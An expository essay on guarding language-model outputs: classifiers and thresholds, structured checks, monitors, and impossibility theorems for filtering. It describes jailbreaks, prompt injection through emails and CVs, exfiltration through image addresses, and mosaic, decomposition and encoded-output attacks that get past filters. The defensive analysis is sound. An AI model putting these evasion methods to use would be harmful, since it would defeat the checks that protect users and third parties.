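# Structured security checks and content judgement for language-model outputs

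## Two ways to check what a language model produces

Companies build language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text, into products that answer questions, write code, search files and send messages. Any of these products can produce something its developer does not want, such as instructions for a weapon, a customer's private data, or a command that deletes the wrong folder. Training makes such outputs rarer but does not rule them out, so developers also add two kinds of checks around the model. In *content judgement*, a person or another model decides from the meaning of a text whether it is harmful. A *structured check* is a deterministic test of a stated property: the format of the output, the values it contains, where its data came from, or which action it requests.

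### One assistant, two outputs

A company might use a mail assistant that summarises incoming messages, displays the links in them, and can send mail on behalf of the employee who uses it. A supplier writes to ask about delivery dates, and the employee tells the assistant to answer. The assistant drafts two sentences, one stating that the company needs the goods by the 14th and the other that a rival supplier charges 11 percent less.

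The wording alone doesn't show whether that text is harmful. Buyers often quote rival prices to bargain, but the rival's price may fall under a confidentiality clause, and the employee may not have wanted the supplier to see it. A judge would need the contract and some knowledge of the employee's intentions, and even then two sensible colleagues could disagree. It is much easier to check whether the mail goes to an address outside the company. A program compares the part of each recipient address after the @ sign with the company's own domain.

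Most mail to outside addresses is harmless, and a mail assistant that blocked all of it would be useless to the company. The program can instead use the address comparison to detect when data could leave, then hold the message and show it to the employee first. The company wants no confidential data to leave. This is a *security property*, a requirement on what may happen to data or systems. The address comparison is only a proxy for that property, but it is predictable and takes little computation.

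Now suppose the same employee asks the assistant how to make a poison at home, and the assistant displays a correct recipe. The reply is in the correct format and contains no link, and the assistant sends no mail and opens no file. The reply passes every structured check because the harm lies in the information it gives the employee. The developer could block such recipes by forbidding the assistant to write free text, but that would also block the summaries.

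### Policies, filters and thresholds

An *output policy* is a rule that sorts possible outputs into allowed and forbidden. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) models it as a set of forbidden strings. This separates two issues that people often confuse: whether the set is the right one, and whether a program can recognise its members. Enforcing a badly chosen set perfectly does not correct the choice.

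A *filter* is a program that passes or blocks an output before anyone uses it; some papers call it a guard or guardrail. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers should treat filtering as a security problem, and defines a filter as a function $f$ that turns any string into a permitted one. If a string is already in the set of permitted strings $P$, $f$ returns it unchanged; otherwise, $f$ returns some member of $P$, such as a refusal. The constraints that define $P$ can concern meaning ("gives no instructions for illegal activities") or the string itself ("contains no word from this list of slurs"). A program can check for listed slurs directly. For constraints on meaning, developers mostly use a *classifier*, a filter learned from labelled examples, which returns a score that the program compares with a *threshold*.

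In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a configurable filtering platform, the score comes from a language model whose first word of reply is either "safe" or "unsafe". Before it picks a word, the model assigns each candidate a number, $z$, and the platform turns the two numbers into a probability:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}.$$

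With $z_{\text{safe}} = 1$ and $z_{\text{unsafe}} = 2$, the score is about 0.73. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks that output, but a filter running the same model with a threshold of 0.8 passes it.

The filter produces a *false positive* when it blocks an allowed output and a *false negative* when it passes a forbidden one. Lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter, which reduces false negatives but adds false positives. In an invented example, the assistant produces 100,000 outputs a day, 100 of them forbidden. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the allowed outputs, or 999. At 0.2, it catches 95 but wrongly blocks 5 percent of the allowed outputs, or 4,995. The stricter setting stops 15 more forbidden outputs but also blocks 3,996 more allowed ones. Because forbidden outputs are rare in ordinary traffic, small changes in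 the false-positive rate affect far more outputs than similar changes in the false-negative rate. Even at 0.5, more than nine in ten blocked outputs should have been allowed.

Amer and colleagues point out that a filter can let no forbidden output through by blocking everything, or block no permitted output by passing everything. Any useful threshold lies between these extremes, and somebody has to choose it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two ways to do so. The first maximises the sum of the share of harmful examples caught and the share of harmless examples passed. The second, more cautious method bases the threshold on the lowest score that any known harmful example received. It is meant to catch every harmful example in the collection, however many false positives result, but it does not guarantee catching harmful texts outside the collection.

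False positives in field deployments can substantially worsen the experience of users and raise maintenance costs, according to *TWGuard* (2026). Companies therefore make their filters lenient enough to keep the false-positive rate low, and at that setting a classifier that looks accurate on average can be nearly useless. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a classifier that returns only a label with one that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. The reasoning classifier gave 99.8 percent of its scores as practically zero or one, leaving almost no scores in between for a threshold to separate. When the researchers allowed it false positives on only 1 percent of harmless cases, it kept about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful cases it catches). They were presenting a fast classifier of their own, so the comparison deserves some caution, but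 the mechanism is clear.

The address comparison has no threshold to adjust, and it makes no mistakes about addresses. But it produces both false positives and false negatives when judged by the security property it is meant to enforce. It blocks harmless mail to a customer, and it allows a confidential file to be sent to a company address that automatically forwards its mail to an outside account. So "no false positives" is a claim about a particular rule, and it can be true of a structured check that fails to achieve the rule's purpose.

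### Two adversaries

Much of the difficulty comes from people who work against the filter, and they are of two sorts.

In a *jailbreak*, a user finds a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer forbids. For example, an employee might reword a request for a poison recipe until the assistant provides one.

The other is a third party who may never use the assistant. In a *prompt injection*, that person hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it. With the mail assistant, the attacker only has to send an email. It might look like a newsletter but contain an instruction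 to collect the employee's recent messages and send them elsewhere. When the employee asks for a summary, the model receives that instruction along with the rest of the text. David C explains that the model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data and only predicts how the text continues.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at Cato AI Labs reported in December 2026 that a crafted email could make Microsoft's office assistant leak confidential data without the recipient clicking anything, through flaws that Microsoft has since patched.

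People use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. Willison (2024), a software developer who had named prompt injection two years earlier, complained that people kept using the term for jailbreaking. Microsoft still classes both as prompt injection, calling jailbreaking "direct" and the third-party attack "indirect". Here "jailbreak" means an attack by the user, and "prompt injection" means an attack by a third party.

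The two attacks call for different defences because they hurt different people. A jailbreak mainly threatens people outside the system, such as the person the employee means to poison, who has no part in the conversation and no say in how the assistant works. A prompt injection mainly threatens the user, whose messages leak or whose account sends things the user never wrote. Both the developer and the user want to stop a prompt injection, so the program can ask the user for help. Microsoft (2025), in a post about its defences, gives the example of Outlook, where the assistant can draft a message but the user must approve and send it. The same confirmation step doesn't help against a jailbreak, because the user giving approval is the attacker.

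The pattern has exceptions. An injected instruction can hurt people other than the user, for instance by making the assistant send fraudulent links to the user's colleagues, who will trust them because they come from a real account. A jailbreak can embarrass the company that runs the product. Ho's *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks* gives the example of someone coaxing a customer-service tool into offensive replies.

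Structured checks are not always suited to prompt injection, even though most of its best-known damage comes through actions. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) distinguish a content failure, in which a chatbot says something harmful, from an authorization failure, in which an agent (a model that can use tools) does something harmful. They work for a security vendor that builds its tools around checks on actions, but they concede that such checks do nothing when the injected payload is itself text. For example, a planted instruction might tell the assistant to summarise a contract and leave out the penalty clause. No data leaves and no mail goes out, but the employee reads a false summary and signs the contract.

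### Where a check can sit

Between the employee's request and its effects in the world there are five places where a developer can put a check.

| Place | Content judgement | Structured check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, including the mail the model reads | A classifier scores the request for dangerous intent, or the incoming mail for planted instructions | The program withholds files that carry a confidentiality label |
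| Output during generation | A classifier scores the unfinished answer and cuts it off | The program allows only words that fit a fixed format |
| Finished output | A second model rates the whole answer | The program removes links to domains that are not on a list |
| Program that receives the output | A classifier rates the text before the program uses it | The mail window refuses to load images from unknown servers |
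| Action | A model judges whether the mail fits what the employee asked for | The program compares the recipient's address with the company's domain |

Both columns have an entry in every row because the place of a check and its kind are separate choices. For example, the documentation for Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building on models, lists four points where a check can run: the user's input, the call an agent proposes to make to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. Foundry uses classifiers at all four, so moving a check from the text to the action does not by itself replace judgement with a fixed rule.

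Newcomers tend to overlook the program that receives the model's output. An image address in a summary is only text until a browser tries to display the image and contacts the server named in the address. If an attacker has got the model to write private data into that address, the request sends the data to that server. Microsoft notes that the user need not click anything. A classifier may find nothing offensive in the summary, but a mail window that never contacts unknown servers prevents this leak whatever the summary contains.

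The natural tool for checking actions is a *monitor*, a program that observes each action just before it happens and can stop it. Amer and colleagues say its guarantees hold only if the developer can list the harmful actions and the monitor observes every action and can stop each one. The mail assistant can fail to meet any of these conditions. For example, a monitor that watches only outgoing mail can work perfectly and still miss data that leaves through an image address.

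Security engineers have a fairly strong preference for limiting what a system can do over trying to detect malicious text. Microsoft separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails even when the system includes a model. It prefers deterministic defences where they are available, but says that detecting prompt injection deterministically remains an open research problem, so the guarantees cover only what an injected instruction can bring about. David C similarly advises designers to put more weight on safeguards outside the model that limit the system's actions, and less on keeping malicious text away from the model. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people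 by plausible stories. A plausible request is hard to tell from a genuine one by reading it, but a request that sends data out still needs a destination address, which the system can check.

All of this advice concerns third parties who plant instructions. It offers little against the employee with the poison recipe, and people disagree about where harm begins even in far less extreme cases. Whether structured checks are more tractable therefore has to be judged separately for each harm. The answer depends on whether anyone can define a property that a program can test and that tracks the harm closely enough to be worth enforcing, how much legitimate use the rule would block, and whether it would still work against someone who knows about it.

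## The 2023 argument that filtering outputs is a security problem

In the 2023 paper *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues argued that a filter that judges meaning cannot guarantee that it will stop a determined user from getting, for example, a poison recipe. They concluded that collecting more examples and training a better classifier will never be enough. They wanted developers to borrow from computer security, where practitioners often face problems they cannot solve and manage them by limiting what an attacker can reach.

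The 2023 paper uses "censorship" to mean filtering either prompts or outputs. Its filter passes strings in the permitted set $P$ and replaces all others, so the difficulty lies in how the developer specifies $P$. A *semantic* constraint specifies it by meaning, which calls for content judgement. A *syntactic* constraint specifies it by features of the string itself, which a structured check can test. If a user reverses the letters of a listed slur, a syntactic rule against that slur no longer applies, although the rule has still worked as written. A semantic rule against poison recipes still applies to a recipe in French, although the reader must know French to apply it.

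### Everything or nothing

The paper's main theorem is an impossibility result based on that difference. Real models stop at some maximum length, so the theorem is stated for $\Sigma^n$, the finite set of all strings of at most $n$ tokens (the words and word fragments a model produces). It has one assumption about the model and one requirement for the filter.

The assumption is that a user can tell the model to apply any reversible transformation $g$ to its answer $x$, and that the model will then return $g(x)$ instead. "Reversible" means that different strings always map to different strings, so anyone who has the inverse $g^{-1}$ can recover $x$. The paper's invariance requirement is that a filter that blocks $x$ must also block $g(x)$ whenever the recipient has $g^{-1}$, but the filter has no information about which inverse the recipient has.

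Under these conditions $P$ must be either empty or the whole of $\Sigma^n$, so the filter has to block everything or allow everything. For a proof by contradiction, suppose $P$ contains some strings but not all of them. Take a group $p$ of permitted strings and an equally large group $p'$ of forbidden ones; one string in each is enough. Because the groups are the same size, there is a bijection $g$ (a one-to-one pairing) from $p'$ to $p$. Any string from $p$ that the model outputs equals $g(y)$ for some forbidden $y$, and by the assumption the model may have produced it by composing $y$, then applying $g$. The recipient may have $g^{-1}$, so by invariance the string is forbidden, which contradicts its being in the permitted group.

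For example, the permitted group could contain only the string "We need the goods by the 14th" and the forbidden group only a poison recipe. The transformation swaps these two strings and leaves all others unchanged. An employee who has the swap table receives the delivery sentence, looks it up and reads the recipe. A filter that must stop the recipe in every disguise therefore has to block the delivery sentence and, by the same reasoning, every other sentence.

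### What the key contains

To write that swap table, though, the employee must already have the recipe. The proof allows any bijection, including a lookup table that contains the forbidden text, in which case the model's output only points to text the reader already has. The theorem still holds, because invariance concerns whether a string is forbidden, not what the recipient learns. But a developer who wants to keep people from learning the recipe has no reason to care about this case.

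Glukhov and colleagues concede part of the point. They write that real attackers usually do not know the set of permitted outputs in advance, and so would have to pick a transformation without reference to it, such as encryption. The attacker then needs only a short key, and the information does come from the model. But the proof relied on the disguised text looking exactly like an innocent sentence, and encrypted text mostly looks like noise. A developer can block noise, although this also affects users who want compressed files or unusual notations. The dangerous case is a transformation that is short to state and also produces ordinary prose. Such transformations are possible, but the proof does not construct one.

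If outputs have a maximum length, the forbidden ones form a finite list, and a program can check each output against that list without error. Amer and colleagues explain that this does not contradict the theorem, because their own policy is a fixed set of strings, whereas the 2023 policy depends on what the recipient can decode. Under the 2023 policy, the same string can be harmless to one reader and forbidden to another, so an output alone does not determine what its reader will get from it. This conclusion is weaker than "filtering by meaning is impossible" and much harder to dispute.

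It also suggests giving the filter the prompt along with the output. Such a filter might notice an instruction to disguise the answer, and the paper acknowledges that its strict result does not cover this case. The paper responds that a prompt can describe a complicated program, and by Rice's theorem no general procedure can tell what an arbitrary program will do. This is a fair warning about contrived prompts, but it leaves open how well a filter would do on the prompts that attackers actually write.

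The 2023 argument does not cover filters that read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *NeuroFilter* (2026) tests such filters against the transformation argument. Its probes, simple classifiers trained on those activations, flag a malicious request before the model replies, and so before any disguise is applied to the reply. When the output was disguised with a basic letter substitution, the probes kept high accuracy at all but the earliest layers of the model, though with slightly less confidence than on undisguised replies. This shows that the theorem leaves room for a defence, but because the test used a fixed and very simple disguise, it does not show that this defence would withstand an attacker who trains against it.

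It is also uncertain whether models can apply arbitrary transformations. The 2023 paper notes that models often made arithmetic mistakes, and predicts that tools such as code interpreters would close the gap. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) has a stronger basis on this point because it replaces the arbitrary lookup table with cryptographic assumptions. Its limit on output filters holds even for filters with more computing power than the model.

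*Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), the version presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, makes more careful claims than the 2023 version. It keeps the theorem but summarises it conditionally, saying that filtering by meaning is impossible when the output could have come from a transformation that the user knows and the filter does not. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that they studied worst cases, that verifying every edge case may be an overly conservative requirement, and that defences against attackers with limited abilities remain to be developed. They also find it unclear whether the safety community wants guarantees or would accept good test results. Yet the paper's boxed thesis calls current approaches "fundamentally flawed", which seems too strong after those admissions because a worst-case theorem does not show how often a real filter fails.

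### Permitted pieces, forbidden whole

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a user can get forbidden text past a filter without disguising it, because the filter checks one output at a time and people can combine outputs. They call this a Mosaic Prompt and write the forbidden text as $w = S(\{e_1, \dots, e_n\})$, where every piece $e_i$ is permitted and $S$ is the structure that joins them. For example, ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, can be built from functions that are harmless individually. A user who requests them in separate conversations gets past the filter each time, since no single conversation contains the whole program.

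This argument doesn't depend on meaning, so it also applies to structured checks. Suppose a company wants to keep the unit price in a contract confidential, and a program blocks any mail that contains the figure of 40 euros. The assistant tells an outsider in one mail that the order is worth 48,000 euros and in another that it covers 1,200 units. Neither mail contains the price, but the outsider can work it out by dividing the first figure by the second. Anyone who cites the 2023 paper to argue for replacing content judgement with fixed rules has to address this problem, since, according to the paper itself, users can bypass syntactic filtering in the same way.

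Fixed checks on text can still do well in tests. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that searched each response for a set of known secret values leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the comparison eventually failed. The paper credits the result to the fact that no prompt can influence a substring check, and that the list of secrets is finite. Both points hold for the literal values, but a secret can be expressed in infinitely many ways, and a substring check will pass a password that the model has spelled backwards or given out in halves. The absence of leaks therefore reflects the choice of attacks in the test more than any guarantee the check can provide.

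The composition argument has a weakness similar to the problem with the swap table. Any text breaks down into letters, which a filter has to permit, but a user who can put the letters of a recipe in the right order already has the recipe. The paper acknowledges this and concludes that the attack needs a user who knows the structure $S$ and which harmless requests will supply the pieces. How much a model contributes depends on whether the missing knowledge is in the pieces or in the structure, and according to the paper, this has to be assessed case by case.

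The paper also describes an extreme case that has what the transformation theorem lacked, a short key and outputs that look entirely innocent. If a filter permits even two different outputs, each reply can carry one bit, and any text can be written as a sequence of bits. The key is only the agreement about which output stands for 0 and which for 1. It contains none of the text, so over enough conversations a user could recover a text they didn't already have. In theory, then, only a filter that always returns the same output is safe.

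The extreme case, however, takes 16,000 replies to extract a recipe of 2,000 characters at eight bits per character. The model has to follow the scheme without errors, which the authors thought GPT-4 would struggle to do in 2023, and the filter on prompts has to let the unusual instructions through. If a filter permits $N$ different outputs, one reply can carry at most $\log_2 N$ bits. With 1,000 permitted outputs, that is about 10 bits per reply, so the recipe takes about 1,600 replies. Restricting the form of outputs therefore limits how fast information gets out, even under this attack, and gives the developer time to notice.

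Composition also matters much less for some rules than for others. If a rule requires every email to go to an address inside the company, permitted emails cannot add up to a violation, however the assistant divides the contents among them. Permitted outputs can still add up to a violation of "nobody outside learns the price", because people can infer a price from other facts. This may be why the recipient's abilities matter so much to the authors. According to the 2024 paper, a tool such as a mail program may be unable to assemble permitted outputs into something forbidden. In the 2023 version, the tool may be able to, which looks like a slip, since the sentence contrasts the tool with a human user.

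### Filters with a memory

A natural defence against composition is to let the filter remember earlier requests. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) works out how much memory this takes. It models a conversation as a game of $N$ turns between an attacker and a defender, and calls the conversation a mosaic if every turn is safe by itself but the whole is harmful.

The paper's first result concerns an ambiguous fragment, a request that is useful to answer in one conversation and completes a mosaic in another. A warehouse worker might ask the assistant how many units the company ordered. Someone who already has the total value might ask the same question and use the answer to calculate the price. A defender that receives only the current request must treat both people alike, so it can block every such attack only by refusing the warehouse worker too. Checking a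 fixed window of recent requests does not help in general, because the attacker can ask for the total first and wait until that request has dropped out of the window before asking for the number of units.

A running record of whatever matters for safety, called a watchman, can help. Under explicit assumptions, a defender with a watchman never fails and still answers some harmless requests. But an exact watchman may need a number of states that grows exponentially. Finding out whether a request completes a mosaic can also take exponentially many queries if the defender can only ask a black box whether a given combination is malicious. These are again worst cases, and the paper also reports that models trained against such attacks became more robust, including on objectives absent from training.

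Memory covers only the requests that reach it. Glukhov and colleagues point out in *Position* that an attacker can spread the pieces over several accounts or over different companies' public models. A record at one company would then contain only a few harmless questions.

### Templates and trust levels

The 2023 paper's remedies restrict the system more severely than an ordinary filter does. Glukhov and colleagues consider lists of banned words too weak, since a misspelled word escapes the list and still carries its meaning. They propose allowing only a small set of approved outputs, each a template of fixed words and named slots. In their example of a mail assistant, a classifier picks the template that best fits each incoming message, such as a template for a named sender requesting a meeting on a certain date about a certain topic, and the program fills in the slots.

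Because the set of templates is finite, people can read and test every template before anyone uses the system. If the output goes to another program, they can also check what each template makes that program do. Encryption no longer helps an attacker much, because an encrypted recipe has almost no chance of matching an approved template.

The 2023 paper claims that developers can vet the templates regardless of what the slots contain, but a topic slot that accepts any text would accept a fraudulent link or a recipe. The 2024 version also restricts the slots to permitted options and has ordinary software fill them. This makes the guarantee for a single output sound, but it limits what the assistant can say. For example, the assistant can tell a supplier that the company needs the goods by a certain date, but it can't add that half the order could come a week later unless somebody has thought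 of that sentence beforehand.

Even then, the guarantee covers only one output at a time. To rule out composition, the developer would have to check combinations of templates, and 1,000 templates yield a billion ordered sequences of three. The authors say such verification could be "unreasonably expensive". They also consider using templates for prompts as well as outputs. If the model then answers deterministically, the developer can store all the answers in a table and remove the model. An attacker would have no model to exploit, but the product would bear little resemblance to a language model.

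Their other remedy is access control. Following security models from the 1970s, they give every user, model, tool and file a level of trust. A tool may carry out instructions only from a user or model at its own level or above, and a model may read only files at its own level or above. This protects an assistant that works with the employee's authority from a newsletter with hidden instructions, but only by preventing the assistant from reading the newsletter at all. The authors accept that the scheme is too restrictive on its own.

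With templates, a low-trust model with no tools can read the newsletter and select an approved summary, and only that summary passes to the trusted assistant. Combining templates with trust levels is a good answer to prompt injection, where the attacker is a low-trust outsider. It does nothing to stop a trusted employee who wants the poison recipe, so the authors hope only that syntactic methods will protect tools and data, and don't promise that the text itself will be harmless.

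### Measuring what leaks

Four of the five authors later changed the aim for harmful knowledge. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a security adversary, who either succeeds or fails at getting the model to produce a particular forbidden output, from an inferential adversary, who can learn what they want from answers that are all permitted. Against an inferential adversary, the developer should limit how much they can learn from the answers.

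They measure this by the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question, before and after the conversation:

$$\text{leakage} = p_{\text{after}} \, \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}.$$

If an attacker's confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9, leakage is about 1.98 with natural logarithms. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the ratio is the same but leakage is only about 0.02, because the attacker's confidence is still very low. Leakage is zero for someone who was already certain, because they learn nothing. This fixes the oddest feature of the transformation theorem, which counts an employee who has written the recipe into a swap table as a successful attacker.

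To test this, the researchers had a small model break forbidden multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry into innocent-looking ones, put these to a larger model, and combine the answers. A classifier, Llama Guard 3, filtered both the prompts and the replies, and the researchers used only questions that it flagged when asked directly. For comparison, they ran PAIR, an established automated jailbreak. On the biology questions, with one of the two small models, average leakage was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for PAIR. Decomposition triggered the filter about 0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15 for PAIR, in attacks of typically six exchanges.

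Decomposition did better in all four comparisons, though on chemistry with that same small model the difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.317$). Multiple-choice questions also favour decomposition, since a little information can be enough to choose among a few options, and answering one is far from being able to make anything. Still, the experiment supports the central claim that a filter can work correctly on every output while the attacker learns the information it was supposed to protect.

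A mechanism satisfies the corresponding guarantee, a leakage budget, if expected leakage over $k$ questions stays below a bound $\epsilon$ for every set of $k$ questions and every attacker in a specified class. If each answer separately leaks at most $\epsilon$, then $k$ answers leak at most $k\epsilon$ plus a term for dependence between the answers, which is zero under some conditions. The approach comes from privacy research. Deleting names from a dataset failed to hide people's identities because combinations of other attributes still identified them. Researchers responded with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result.

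Glukhov and colleagues also construct a mechanism that meets the bound. It returns the model's real answer with probability $t$ and an empty or otherwise safe string the rest of the time, where $t$ is $\epsilon$ divided by the largest expected leakage from any single question, capped at 1. Suppose the largest leakage is 1 and the developer allows a total of 0.5 over 100 questions, with no dependence between answers. Each answer may leak 0.005, so $t = 0.005$, and an honest user gets a real answer once in 200 attempts on average. Usefulness falls by the same factor. A smarter mechanism could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that under any such mechanism, when an honest user wants to know nearly the same thing as an attacker, answers that reveal little to one also reveal little to the other.

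This is far from usable as an engineering standard. Nobody can compute the largest leakage over all possible questions to a real model, or write down what every attacker already believes. The formula also requires a list of forbidden questions and, for each one, the set of answers that would be dangerous to know. A program can add up the leakage once that list exists, but people have to write it and agree on what is harmful enough to include.

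## Which output rules a program can enforce exactly, and at what cost

A program might be unable to enforce an output policy, such as a list of forbidden outputs, even if people agree on the policy and write it down without ambiguity. Amer and colleagues work out when a program can block every forbidden output and also pass every permitted one. They prove that this depends on the policy and on what the model can produce, so for some policies no filter can do both. Their paper is a first-version preprint from November 2026, but it relies on theorems from the 1930s and 1950s, and the central proof is short enough to check by hand.

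### Decidable policies

A policy is *decidable* if a single algorithm always finishes and gives the right verdict on every string, however long it takes. For example, a ban on listed slurs is decidable.

Some precise questions can't be answered by any algorithm. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Suppose someone had a checker that could. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will finish and finishes if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong in both cases. Running a program and waiting can't show that it will run forever either, since a program that has run for a year may still finish.

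Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property that depends on a program's results and not on how its text is written, such as "returns a negative number for some input". Unless all programs have the property or none do, no algorithm can decide which ones have it.

### When an exact filter exists

Amer and colleagues treat a model as a function $G(u, r)$ that returns an output given a prompt $u$ and a seed $r$, which fixes the model's random choices. The policy is a set $B$ of forbidden strings. A filter $F(u, w)$ takes the prompt and the output $w$, and must always either block or pass the output. The filter is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both.

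Their first theorem concerns a model that can produce every finite string, given the right prompt and seed. For such a model, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

Half of the proof is immediate. If an algorithm decides $B$, a filter can run that algorithm on each output and block whatever $B$ forbids.

For the other half, suppose an exact filter exists, and take any string $w$. The filter needs a prompt as well as $w$, and its verdict is only reliable for prompts that could have led to $w$. So a program tries pairs of prompt $u$ and seed $r$ one after another until it finds a pair for which $G(u, r) = w$. This search always ends because the model can produce every string. The program then runs the filter on $u$ and $w$, and the verdict is correct because the filter is exact. The search and the filter together decide $B$, so if no algorithm decides $B$, there can't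 be an exact filter.

A filter for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If it were wrong about only finitely many strings, adding a table with the right verdicts for those strings would make it exact, which the theorem rules out. A sound filter must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs, and a permissive filter must pass infinitely many forbidden ones.

Replacing the filter with a language model doesn't help, since a language model is also an algorithm. Adding randomness doesn't help either, because every randomized filter has some output on which it is wrong at least half the time. If a policy forbids infinitely many strings, no algorithm can determine from the code of an arbitrary filter whether that filter is sound. People can still prove that particular filters are sound, such as one that blocks everything.

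### Which policies are decidable

A program can enforce most rules about form exactly. It can check a text for banned phrases in one pass, with about one step per character. The rule can also depend on some context, for example by banning a word unless a certain other word directly follows it. Checking that brackets nest correctly takes a more powerful kind of program, but it is still decidable.

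Rules about truth are harder to enforce. Amer and colleagues consider a policy that forbids every false sentence of arithmetic and no true one. By Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no machine can list all the true sentences of arithmetic without also listing false ones, so the policy is undecidable. A mail assistant can still check an invoice, because a program can verify by multiplication that 1,200 units at 40 euros cost 48,000 euros. The difficulty comes from sentences about all numbers, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", which no amount of checking examples can confirm. If such sentences use addition but no multiplication, an algorithm can decide all of them.

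The result that matters most in practice is that no filter can always tell what a program will do by reading it. Suppose a company lets its assistant write and run small programs, and wants a filter to block any program that would ever send a payment. For any program $M$, someone can build a new program that runs $M$ with no visible effects and then sends a payment, so it pays if and only if $M$ finishes. A filter that was always right about the new program would therefore solve Turing's problem of deciding whether $M$ finishes, which no program can do for every $M$. Rice stated his theorem for the results that programs return, but Amer and colleagues restate it for the actions programs perform, because a program can do damage without ever returning a result.

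Running a program for long enough will reveal any payment it makes, but may never confirm that it makes none.

Either of two changes makes the question decidable again. The company can ask only whether the program pays within its first million steps, and find out with a test run. It can also restrict the assistant to programs whose maximum running time can be worked out from their text, for example by allowing loops only with a fixed number of repetitions. A layout rule that doesn't limit what programs can compute leaves the question undecidable, so a structured check that code is well formed can't establish whether the code pays.

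The last policy concerns the effect of a message on its reader. Amer and colleagues imagine a reader who exactly carries out any program encoded in a message, with unlimited time and memory. No algorithm can decide which messages lead such a reader to a harmful action, because it would also have to answer the undecidable question about programs. But no person reads like this, and they warn that the result "is not a theorem about persuasion". It also doesn't apply to an agent that reads documents, even one that planted instructions easily influence.

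So the theorems don't prove that poison recipes are impossible to recognise. The first obstacle to deciding that policy is that nobody has written down which strings count as poison recipes, so there is no set $B$ to decide. A chemist with a clear instruction might classify nearly all real cases correctly. Citing Rice's theorem against content classifiers in general misapplies it.

### Watching the action instead of predicting it

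Monitoring a program as it runs is much easier than filtering it beforehand, because monitoring only requires recognising the next action, while filtering requires predicting everything the program will ever do.

In the formal version, a program has performed a sequence of actions $s$ and is about to perform another action $a$. The monitor examines the sequence $sa$ and either allows $a$ or stops the program. A policy for monitors is a set of forbidden sequences, and any continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if this set is decidable.

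Checking whether a sequence of actions breaks the rule against payments is trivial, because the forbidden sequences are those that contain the action "send payment". The monitor lets the program that runs $M$ continue for as long as it takes. If the program reaches the payment, the monitor stops it just before the money leaves, and otherwise the monitor never interferes. A monitor that observes every action and can stop each one can therefore enforce this rule without error, even though no filter can enforce it exactly by reading the program.

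The monitor can also use the history. If a company forbids total payments above 1,000 euros, the monitor can add up the amounts and stop any payment that would take the total over the limit. An attacker therefore can't get around the limit by splitting a large payment into small ones. The mosaic attacks in the 2023 argument are harder to stop because pieces of information don't combine as simply as payments do.

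Fred Schneider showed in work on enforceable security policies that a monitor that can only stop a program can block actions but can't make them happen. For example, it can't enforce a rule that the assistant must eventually pay every valid invoice, because a program that hasn't paid yet may still do so. Monitors that can also suppress or insert actions can enforce more rules. Stopping a program can also cause damage, for instance if it has deleted the old price list but not yet written the new one.

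The company also has to express its concern as a list of actions. A monitor can recognise "send payment", but recognising "send a fraudulent payment" requires a judgement about the invoice behind it. The company can instead write a rule about approved payees and amounts, which a monitor can enforce exactly. Whether that stops fraud depends on how well the company chose the rule.

### When the harm is the text itself

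The monitor loses its advantage if the forbidden event is the delivery of a text. Amer and colleagues model this with a special action that delivers whatever the program has written so far. Before the program performs this action, the monitor has to decide whether the text is in $B$, just as the filter did, so no monitor is exact if $B$ is undecidable.

Suppose the assistant emails a supplier a small program that deletes the supplier's files when someone runs it. On the company's side, the assistant only writes text and sends an email, both ordinary actions, so a monitor there could help only by judging the attachment. A monitor on the supplier's machine can block the deletion itself, so moving the check to where the harm becomes an action makes exact enforcement possible again.

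A developer cannot monitor someone following a poison recipe at home, so preventing it requires judging the text or the request. This is a stronger reason for content judgement than any claim that classifiers are accurate, because it holds even if they are bad.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorem about filters doesn't apply as stated to real models. Their outputs have a maximum length, so a finite list of forbidden outputs would be an exact filter. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ outputs of exactly 100 tokens, so the list would be too long to write.

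Amer and colleagues prove only that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce a correct filter for every length limit $n$. Engineers would therefore need new insight to build correct filters as the limit grew. For a developer with one model and one length limit, this is a much weaker obstacle than "impossible" suggests, because a shorter exact filter may still exist for that model.

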